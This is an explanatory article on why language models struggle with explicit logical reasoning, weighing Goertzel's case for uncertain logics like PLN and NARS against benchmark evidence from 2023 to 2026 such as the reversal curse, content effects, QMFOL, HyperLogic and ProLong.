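# Why large language models fail at explicit logical reasoning, and whether uncertain logic can fill the gap

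## What is the claim about language models and logic?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Explicit logical reasoning means deriving conclusions from stated premises, step by step, using rules that anyone can check. Critics have argued for years that a system built to predict text cannot do this reliably. Some of them, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also argue that general reasoning needs a hybrid system that combines a language model with a separate symbolic reasoner, whose logic must handle uncertain knowledge. Goertzel made this argument in 2023 and 2024, about models much weaker than those of late 2026.

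*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes a problem that the logician and cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord presented at a conference in June 2023 as one that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could not solve. The task is to find an integer n such that, if n is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any integer that is not prime, such as 4, is a correct answer. In logic, a conditional "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Here Q is false whatever n is, since many positive integers are not prime, so the conditional is true exactly when n is not prime. It is false for n = 7, for example.

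The question needs almost no arithmetic. In the same months, GPT-4 could reproduce the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is harder mathematics but appears on many web pages. Goertzel argues that ChatGPT "knows" that a false statement implies every statement but cannot apply that fact here. By September 2023, GPT-4 answered correctly when it had a plugin for writing and running code. Goertzel does not explain what the code contributed. The model may have run a program that tried 1, 2, 3 and so on and evaluated the conditional for each, which would have replaced the inference with exact computation, or it may have improved in the meantime. This is one question with no reported number of trials, so it illustrates a distinction but proves very little.

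Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, claims that engineers can teach a language model rules of inference, but that the model will acquire them only as implications, not as derivation rules. *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the two. A derivation rule, such as "from P and 'if P then Q', conclude Q", is built into a logic program, which applies it automatically. An implication, such as "if there is lightning, there will be thunder", is content that a system acquires and may or may not use. The worry that adding premises never supplies the act of inferring is old. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q" but refuses Q until Achilles writes down a further premise allowing the step, then another allowing that one, without end.

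### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this next-token prediction produces longer text, such as an essay.

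Suppose a language model has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. If the model answers at once, it has to calculate "16:15" in very few passes through the network. A chain of thought is a set of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer: 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes after that is 16:15. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so it can spread the calculation over many passes.

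A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. For the train problem, the training program would sample many attempts and reward those that end in 16:15. This would make similar chains more probable, including ones that contain a slip such as "15:75" and then correct it. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model in September 2024. Goertzel's 2023 paper came out before then, and his December 2024 paper cites it for the claim that language models fail at logic.

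### Entailment, validity and degrees of support

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Tests of logical reasoning often ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a set of premises. Suppose the premises are "every heron in the reserve wears a ring" and "Ada is a heron in the reserve". Then "Ada wears a ring" is true, "Ada wears no ring" is false, and "Ada is five years old" is uncertain, because the premises entail neither that statement nor its negation. The label "uncertain" does not indicate how probable the statement is. An uncertain logic, the remedy that Goertzel favours, is instead a formal system whose statements carry degrees of support and whose rules calculate the degree for each conclusion.

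An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is false. "Some birds swim; penguins are birds; so penguins swim" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises would still be true if ducks were the only birds that swam. The penguin example is more likely to mislead a text predictor, because each of its sentences is likely to appear in text.

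Valid steps of this kind are deductions. Two other forms of inference go beyond what the premises guarantee. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, treats all three as ways to join two statements that share a term:

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Herons are birds. Birds lay eggs. | Herons lay eggs. | Nothing, if both premises hold without exception |
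| Induction | Herons are birds. Herons eat fish. | Birds eat fish. | Finches are birds and eat seeds |
| Abduction | Herons lay eggs. Birds lay eggs. | Herons are birds. | Crocodiles lay eggs too |

Induction generalises from cases. Abduction infers a shared category, as here, or a likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it rained. People can't do without either in ordinary life, but neither is deductively valid, so a logic that includes them has to track how much support each conclusion has.

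A single number cannot show both how much of the evidence favours a statement and how much evidence there is. If 9 of 10 observed herons ate fish, and 900 of 1,000 observed egrets did, the share of favourable evidence, called the strength of the statement, is 0.9 in both cases. Confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much evidence the strength is based on, is much higher for the egrets. If the next bird of each kind does not eat fish, the strength for herons drops to 9 of 11, about 0.82, while the strength for egrets barely changes. The two systems at the centre of this dispute are the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Wang designed, and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which Goertzel developed with colleagues. Both attach a strength and a confidence to every statement.

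### Goertzel's argument

Language models propose likely continuations of text, which Goertzel considers an awkward way to pursue truth. He grants that truth could in principle be restated as a probability of continuation, but denies that the transformer networks of 2023 managed this. His claim is a practical one about a type of system, and training could change whether it holds. Reinforcement learning does change which continuations are likely, by favoring the sort of text that earned a reward for correct answers.

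Goertzel then argues that producing likely text is not the same as making valid inferences. Besides the prime question, he gives the example of GPT-4 multiplying 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944. Its answer had the right first three digits but was about a thousand times too small. He comments that the model estimates fairly well but presents the estimate as a calculation.

The next premise is that errors multiply over many steps. Goertzel thinks each step has decent odds of being plausible nonsense, and that one such step will probably make everything after it useless. How fast the errors grow depends on assumptions that need their own discussion. The premise fits poorly with a finding about GPT-3 that he quotes a few pages earlier and thinks roughly true of GPT-4. The models were good at single deduction steps but went wrong in planning, because they did not systematically explore the alternatives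 when several valid steps were available. A checker that rejects bad steps would prevent nonsense, but it would do much less for a system whose steps are all valid but don't reach the conclusion.

Most of what people reason about is uncertain, so a general reasoner needs more than exact logic. The standard tools are Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables whose probabilities depend on one another, and Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical formulas. Goertzel holds that neither effectively covers quantifiers ("every", "some") or higher-order expressions, such as a statement about another statement ("Ann doubts that every swan is white"). The qualifier "effectively" is needed because the formulas in a Markov logic network may contain quantifiers, though programs usually expand them over a finite list of objects. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*,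 point out that researchers built probabilistic logics with the full expressive power of first-order logic decades ago. These scaled badly and largely left open where the probabilities come from. I would therefore weaken the premise. Expressive uncertain logics exist, and the open problem, which PLN and NARS also face, is to make one that runs at scale with reliable probabilities.

Goertzel concludes that general reasoning needs a logic like PLN or NARS, with the language model as one component. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* (2023), he writes that neural networks of this kind could form part of a general intelligence, "but not the main cognitive part". A chatbot that calls a calculator or a code interpreter does not satisfy him, because the language model is still in charge, and he wants an architecture in which it need not be. He concedes that systems based on explicit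 logic had not yet combined generality with large scale.

### Who agrees and who does not

Wang shares the diagnosis and states it in a form that better test scores cannot easily refute. He accepts that language models solve many "reasoning problems", but says they do so without a "reasoning mechanism" in the established sense. He says they lack validity, reliability, justifiability and explainability. Only a lack of the first two would show up as wrong answers.

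Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, agrees that a hybrid is needed. Belle and Marcus call a solver distinct from the language model "unavoidable" and think hybrids are likely necessary for progress but not sufficient. They leave open what kind of logic the solver should use. Their definition of a hybrid is also much broader than Goertzel's and includes a language model with a code interpreter. GPT-4's eventual success with the prime question therefore counts as evidence for hybrids under their definition, but not under Goertzel's, which would class the system as a patched chatbot.

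In *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive "Reasoning" from LLMs*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) proposed a remedy based on exact logic, in which logic software corrects or rejects a model's reasoning while an intelligence analyst works with the model. They were promoting their own platform, much as Goertzel and Wang were each defending a logic they had designed. These interests are no reason to dismiss any of them, but they make the agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks.

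The opposing view is that prediction, with enough training, yields reasoning. Wang quotes the slogan that next-token prediction is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some in the industry consider the question settled. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman both declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, Brockman with some hedging. It adds that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, which is as much a problem for Goertzel's "general reasoning" as for Huang's claim.

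In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke at the expense of people who still use "stochastic parrots", a dismissive phrase for language models from 2021. Two days later Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. He doubts that the method will carry over to fields where nothing like Lean can check the work. Lean is symbolic and exact, so even on Marcus's reading the result is no evidence for uncertain logic.

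Someone can reject language models as the road to general intelligence without endorsing logic. Goertzel quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calling language models an "off-ramp" on that road, and Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) lists him among those who spent a decade disparaging neurosymbolic hybrids.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

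Goertzel claims that language models fail at explicit logic, that their statistical nature causes this failure, and that uncertain logic is the remedy. Each claim could be true even if the next one is false.

Whether language models fail at logical reasoning has to be tested, and the results can go out of date. GPT-4's trouble with a question in June 2023 is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Human performance matters too. *LLMs can't reason?* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, replied to complaints that language models cannot reason by saying that anyone with experience of human interactions knows the same sort of behaviour. In the Wason selection task, which Wang mentions, people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people turn over the even number,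 which cannot refute the rule, and leave the odd number, which can.

The same failure can have different causes. If the cause is likelihood, a model should do worse when the wording becomes strange but the logical form stays the same, for example when "heron" is replaced with a made-up word. If the model fails on long deductions even when the wording is familiar, the cause may be the architecture or too little training. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* reports on a review that attributes the failures to the transformer architecture itself, while other scientists expect the same architecture to reach human-level cognition.

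The claim that uncertain logic can fill the gap needs the most evidence. Every statement in Bringsjord's question is plainly true or false, so exact logic is enough to answer it, and degrees of belief would add nothing. Uncertain logic has to be shown to help on problems whose premises are doubtful, which means comparing a language model using PLN or NARS with the same model alone, and with the same model using an exact solver or an ordinary probabilistic program.

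## Which logical errors have been documented, and which remain?

Researchers documented most of the well-known logical failures of language models between 2022 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Some of these failures have since shrunk to a few percentage points in the strongest models, while others return when a model has to answer without a chain of thought. In tests from 2026, the clearest remaining weakness is that models lose track of very long deductions. Researchers found it only after building problems far larger than those in the old benchmarks.

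### Facts that models learn in one direction

A person who learns that Oslo is the capital of Norway can also name Norway's capital. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models often cannot do this with facts from their training text. They invented facts about fictitious people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50% of the time and the right name 0% of the time, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

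GPT-4 showed a similar gap on questions about real people. It named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues could not see how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

A model trained on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A" because of how training stores facts. GPT-4 makes this elementary inference easily when "A is B" is in the prompt. A database of identities would return the fact in either direction, but the network has to learn each direction from examples.

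By 2026 the gap had become much smaller in practice. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could reproduce in their original context, to rule out plain ignorance. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions correctly in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. A chain of thought cut the difference from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, which suggests that the models store the link but have trouble retrieving it.

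The comparison with 2023 is loose because facts on Wikipedia probably occur in both orders somewhere in the training text, while Berglund's invented facts did not. New training methods can also remove the curse, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that they do so by making the model store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately. If that is right, models now miss fewer reversed facts but still have not learned from their training text that "A is B" implies "B is A".

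### Believable conclusions

The premises "all students read" and "some people who read write essays" do not imply that some students write essays, because the people who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway, but far fewer accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on logical form. In one classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

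In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave such problems to people and to models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, arguments with two premises like the one about students, every model did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. The models' main error, like people's, was calling an argument valid because its conclusion sounded true. On simple comparisons, such as completing "if puddles are bigger than seas, then ...", the models were nearly always right, and the content made no significant difference to accuracy. On the Wason card task, realistic rules helped both people and models, and the models generally outscored the people. These results fit the view that models pick up human habits from human text, but they don't show that models reason worse than people do.

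*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later studies that found the same bias in other forms of argument. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition for research groups, used 960 syllogisms balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers divided each system's accuracy by a number that grew with its content effect. The bias persists in small models. One entrant, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, which has about four billion parameters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that chains of thought of up to 512 tokens often justified the believable answer.

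Large reasoning models do better. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had to decide, for each of the 256 classic forms of syllogism, whether its statements could all be true together. With ordinary words, it made only one error (99.6% accuracy), though some of its correct decisions came with wrong explanations. The experiment did not compare believable with unbelievable statements, but a single error leaves little room for a content effect.

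Open reasoning models can also err in the opposite direction, by following formal logic where common sense rejects it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) covers ten patterns of inference, with 20 problems for each, including some on which textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree. In classical logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" entails "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because a conditional with a false first part is true. Most people reject this inference, but the reasoning models accepted it almost every time. When told to judge by common sense, they moved only part of the way towards the ordinary judgement. Ozeki and colleagues regard this as a defect, since users mostly want everyday reasoning. It is also evidence against the claim that language models cannot apply formal rules. Bringsjord's question about primes,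 which GPT-4 failed in 2023, depends on the same rule.

Models can also hold on too firmly to their own conclusions. Much everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a conclusion stands until new evidence undermines it. For example, we presume that a bird flies until we learn that it is a penguin. In the tests of *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "no" in only 3.5% of the cases where new evidence required it. This bias toward keeping a conclusion was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though it was small in Gemma 4 12B, so size alone does not remove it. This matters more for Goertzel's argument than the syllogisms do, because uncertain logics are meant for revising conclusions when new evidence arrives.

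### Facts that models can state but not combine

A model may know who directed *Jaws* and when Steven Spielberg was born, and still fail to say what year the director of *Jaws* was born. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with naming this the compositionality gap. Each fact the answer depends on is one hop, so the *Jaws* question has two. To answer immediately, the model has to retrieve Spielberg's name without writing it out, then use it to look up the year.

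Current models still fail at questions that require linking several facts when they can't write anything down. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using facts that each model could recall individually. They correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions that needed four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, all three models were right at least 94% of the time up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi fell to 29% and the other two were at chance. In a similar test on invented networks of linked items, 12 more models, from under one billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same collapse at two hops.

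Larger training runs improve two-hop reasoning only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, among models trained for the study, only the largest, with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to answer two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. Even these reached only about 50% accuracy, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

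In all of these tests, the model must answer without writing out the intermediate step. Writing "the director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg" first would turn one two-hop question into two easy ones. The gap therefore matters mainly where a model answers immediately, as many cheap or fast services do, or where its chain of thought skips a step.

### Choosing steps and ignoring irrelevant rules

The 2023 paper *Language models are greedy reasoners*, by Abulhair Saparov and He He, introduced a test called PrOntoQA. Its problems consist of short facts and rules, often false in the real world so that models can't rely on memory. Suppose every cat is a reptile, every cat is a dancer and every reptile is blue, and the question is whether Tom the cat is blue. A valid first step could be "Tom is a reptile", which leads to the answer, or "Tom is a dancer", which leads no further.

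In 2023, Goertzel quoted the finding that GPT-3 planned poorly on such problems, although its individual steps were valid. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) reports that Saparov and He also noticed that the order of the facts and rules affected the models' reasoning, although order has no bearing on what follows from them.

McGinness and Baumgartner tested models on the hardest version of PrOntoQA, which includes false rules and irrelevant statements, using problems of one to three steps. Guessing would score 50%. In December 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 47% and GPT-4 scored 83%. When the prompt told GPT-4 to start from the question and work backwards to the facts, it scored 99%. In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 93% without special instructions, Claude 3 Opus 83% and Llama 3.1 405B 73%. McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that progress had stalled, because nearly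 all of the gain since GPT-4 came from models writing out their steps unprompted. That conclusion was soon outdated, since reasoning models arrived a month later.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder successor that shows what reasoning models changed. It generates problems from logical formulas, has a language model put them into English, and uses a theorem prover to check that the English version still has the intended answer. Each problem has a chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rules, a similar range of extra conditions and alternatives, and up to 20 distractor rules, which share a term with the real rules but never change the answer. The model being tested has to label a conclusion true, false or unknown, so guessing scores about a third.

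Over all 2,880 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0% and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort 97.4%. Both stayed close to those scores on chains of 20 rules. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3%. The distractors alone had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
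| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% |

Irrelevant rules still lower weaker models' scores by 9 to 26 points, but lower the two strongest models' scores by less than 2. Greedy planning would also lower scores on these problems, because an irrelevant rule offers a valid step that doesn't help reach the answer. The strongest reasoning models have therefore largely overcome greedy planning on problems of this size.

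Most of the errors that Zheng and colleagues inspected by hand came from models stopping too early, often answering "unknown" when the premises ruled the conclusion out. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 did this on 88% of the false conclusions. A few errors came from outside knowledge. One problem stated that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and asked whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek V3.2 used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true". The official answer is "unknown", because the premises don't mention odd numbers. The model's answer was wrong under the test's rules, although a mathematician who took the words at their usual meaning would probably have given the same one.

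### Rules that contradict training

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairly direct test of Pei Wang's claim that language models acquire rules only as content, which they may or may not use. Models received short programs in a simplified version of C, with formal rules for what each symbol does, and had to work out the final value of every variable.

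In one condition the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". Under these rules "x = 7 + 2" sets x to 5, and a loop that runs "while i < 3" never starts if i is 0. In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, so that only the supplied rules gave them meaning. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. The table gives accuracy for one of them, on short programs written by people.

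| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted for steps | 77% | 48% | 2% |

Most of the models could follow new rules for symbols they had hardly ever seen, but did much worse when a familiar symbol had a new meaning. They seem to have slipped back into the usual meaning of the plus sign partway through. An inability to apply supplied rules doesn't explain this, because the unfamiliar symbols should then have been at least as hard. Nor does misreading the notation, because most models were nearly perfect at matching each rule to a description in English.

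How much the models relied on the old meaning varied with notation and program length, which should not matter. QwQ 32B's accuracy fell to 7% in the notation shown here but only to 71% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the exchange on short programs but not on long ones. On machine-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, its accuracy was 69% under the usual meanings and 39% under the exchanged ones. No model got the complete step-by-step record of a program's execution right more than 35% of the time.

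These models date from 2025. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (September 2026) tested open coding models on the related task of predicting whether a program will finish or halt with an error and, if it halts, which rule it broke. Accuracy again fell sharply when the rules changed familiar meanings. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Wang's description is fair for the models they did test, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on short programs as though it had adopted the new rules.

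### Older benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models

A benchmark is useful for comparing models only while their scores on it differ. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 problems from each of seven established logic benchmarks, at the highest reasoning setting. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three scores for each benchmark.

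| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| SATBench | 97% | 98% | 1 |
| FOLIO | 84.5% | 86% | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 98.5% | 100% | 1.5 |
| DivLogicEval | 77.5% | 80.5% | 3 |
| LogicBench | 77.5% | 87% | 9.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 69% | 81% | 12 |

The gap is at most three points on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of those five are close to solved, including ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on. FOLIO is harder to interpret. All three models score about 85%, but an audit that Zhang and colleagues cite found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's formalisations, and correcting the answers changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Part of the missing 15% may therefore be due to errors in the benchmark rather than the models.

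HyperLogic is an attempt to make problems hard again. Students with some training in logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese, and AI agents rewrote them with more branches, misleading clues and sub-questions, without solving them. Two other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then translated each problem into a formal model, a solver calculated the answers, and a human expert settled discrepancies. The same two models came first and second in the results. If both misread a sentence in the same way, the official answer might contain their mistake. The expert review was meant to catch such cases, but the models' role in producing the answers is a reason for some caution about the size of their lead.

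The easier part, HyperLogic-Base, has 195 problems with 922 sub-questions, and a problem counts as solved only if every sub-question is right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77.6%, Claude Opus 5 74.2%, and the other five models between 44.6% and 57.9%. The strict scoring makes the failures look larger than they are, since GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6% of the sub-questions right. If errors fell at random, a model with that accuracy would solve about 70% of problems, which have an average of 4.7 sub-questions each.

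At least half of every model's errors on Base came from listing the possible cases incorrectly, and six of the seven models left out valid cases at least twice as often as they added invalid ones. Misread rules or conditions made up another 12 to 26%. In a hybrid system, the solver does not omit cases, but it cannot correct a rule that the model has misread.

HyperLogic-Hard contains 100 longer problems whose parts depend on one another and so cannot be solved separately. No model solved more than 16% of them when answering directly. Every model did much better when it could write and run code, but none got past 57%.

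### Long deductions: ProLong

The most detailed evidence of a remaining failure comes from Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Prolog is a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and if-then rules, and running it means asking whether a statement follows from them. The benchmark, ProLong, consists of such programs and questions. The model has to say whether the statement is provable. Here is the paper's small example with the names changed:

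```
f(X,Y) :- g(Y,X), h(X).
g(X,Y) :- k(X), m(Y).
m(X) :- n(X).
n(X) :- w(X).
h(c1).   k(c1).   k(c2).   w(c1).
?- f(c1, c2).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for any object. The first line says that f holds of X and Y if g holds of Y and X, in that order, and h holds of X. The fifth line lists four facts, and the last line is the question. The proof works backwards from the question:

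1. For f(c1, c2), the first rule requires g(c2, c1) and h(c1). The fact h(c1) is in the list.
2. For g(c2, c1), the second rule requires k(c2) and m(c1). The fact k(c2) is in the list.
3. For m(c1), the third rule requires n(c1).
4. For n(c1), the fourth rule requires w(c1), which is in the list. The statement is provable.

The longest path uses four rules, so the reasoning depth is 4. With different names, the same program becomes an access policy: an employee may use a system if the company has approved them for it and they have had security training, approval requires a background check, and so on. The researchers change one fact to make an unprovable version. If w(c1) became w(c2), the proof would first fail at step 4. A model that answered "unprovable, because k(c2) is missing" would have the right answer for a wrong reason.

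ProLong contains 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with a provable and an unprovable question, for 2,400 questions in total. Guessing scores 50%. Every predicate (f, g and so on) has only one rule, so a model never has to choose between rules, and greedy planning cannot explain a failure. The difficulty is keeping track of the goals, because most rules have several conditions and the number of goals grows much faster than the depth. The median program has 21 predicates at depth 4, about 230 at depth 10 and about 5,600 at depth 22, where its text is 62,000 tokens long. This explains why GPT-5.4 can be nearly perfect on QMFOL at depth 20, where the problem has a few dozen rules, while stronger models struggle at the same depth in ProLong, where the median program has 1,820 rules.

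All eight reasoning models tested were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best and stayed accurate up to depth 16, but at depth 20 it scored 67%, about what a program would score by solving a third of the problems and guessing the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, then dropped steeply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22.

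As the problems grew, most models drifted towards answering "unprovable". At depth 22 DeepSeek V4 Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable questions, so its 91 correct answers on the unprovable ones are little evidence that it reasoned correctly. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up and default to "no". Oversight could also explain the drift, because a model that overlooks one fact among thousands will conclude that the fact is missing. GPT-5.5's errors look more like oversight. When it wrongly answered "unprovable", it began the proof correctly and then claimed that a necessary fact was absent when it was there. DeepSeek's answers look more like a default, because they blamed arbitrary conditions that the program satisfied.

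Models can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but named the fact that was actually missing only 34 times. In 21 of the other 50 cases, it blamed a condition that was in fact provable, so a quarter of the 84 correct answers clearly rested on a false reason. The true share may be higher, because the model gave only its answer in 14 cases and a vague explanation in 15. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's chain of thought, so the full version may have contained more. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the cases, and the researchers checked a tenth of the problems by hand.

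Depth and length rise together in ProLong, so the main results cannot show which of them lowers accuracy. To separate them, the researchers wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of every even depth from 0 to 10 about each one, so that question depth changed while program length stayed the same. They tested four open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three Qwen models, the smallest with four billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy.

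| Depth of question | Original test | Length of program (tokens) | Shared program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

At depth 0 the model only has to check whether one fact is in the list. Lengthening the program from 133 to 2,600 tokens lowered accuracy on this trivial task by almost 14 points. With the length fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17 points. In a statistical model of the individual answers, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.58, and the same increase in depth multiplied them by about 0.70. Length and depth both reduce accuracy, at least for these four models up to depth 10. Nobody ran this control on GPT-5.5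 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The models had no tools, so the results show only what a model can do by writing. That makes them the right test of Goertzel's first claim, that language models fail at explicit logic. They are a poor guide to how someone would use a model for such a task, since a standard Prolog interpreter solves the largest of these problems in half a second.

Output was also limited to 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. At depth 22, the smaller limit leaves about 11 tokens for each of the 5,600 goals, barely enough to write each one down. At depth 14 it leaves about 85, which is plenty, and Claude Opus 4.7 was already failing soon after that depth. The limit clearly hurt two of the Qwen models, which ran out of tokens before answering even at depth 10. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, well below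 the limit, so they cannot have written out the whole proof at the greatest depths.

The eight models came out between February and April 2026, and their makers have released stronger ones since. HyperLogic-Base gives some indirect evidence about two of these, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On sub-questions that asked for a list or count of possible cases, most of the seven models made more errors when the correct answer was large, but these two made fewer. They may therefore be better at keeping track of many cases than the models in ProLong were. However, HyperLogic-Base problems average about 3,300 Chinese characters, much shorter than the programs on which GPT-5.5 broke down.

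## Why do the errors happen?

Goertzel blames the errors on the statistical nature of language models. Researchers have proposed at least five causes that are more specific, and these predict different patterns of failure. For example, limited computation should cause failures on problems that need many reasoning steps, even when the wording is familiar, whereas a bias towards common text should cause failures on unusual problems, even short ones.

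### One pass has too few steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, usually a few dozen. The first layer receives text as vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. In every layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. All the tokens pass through a layer together, so the network can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

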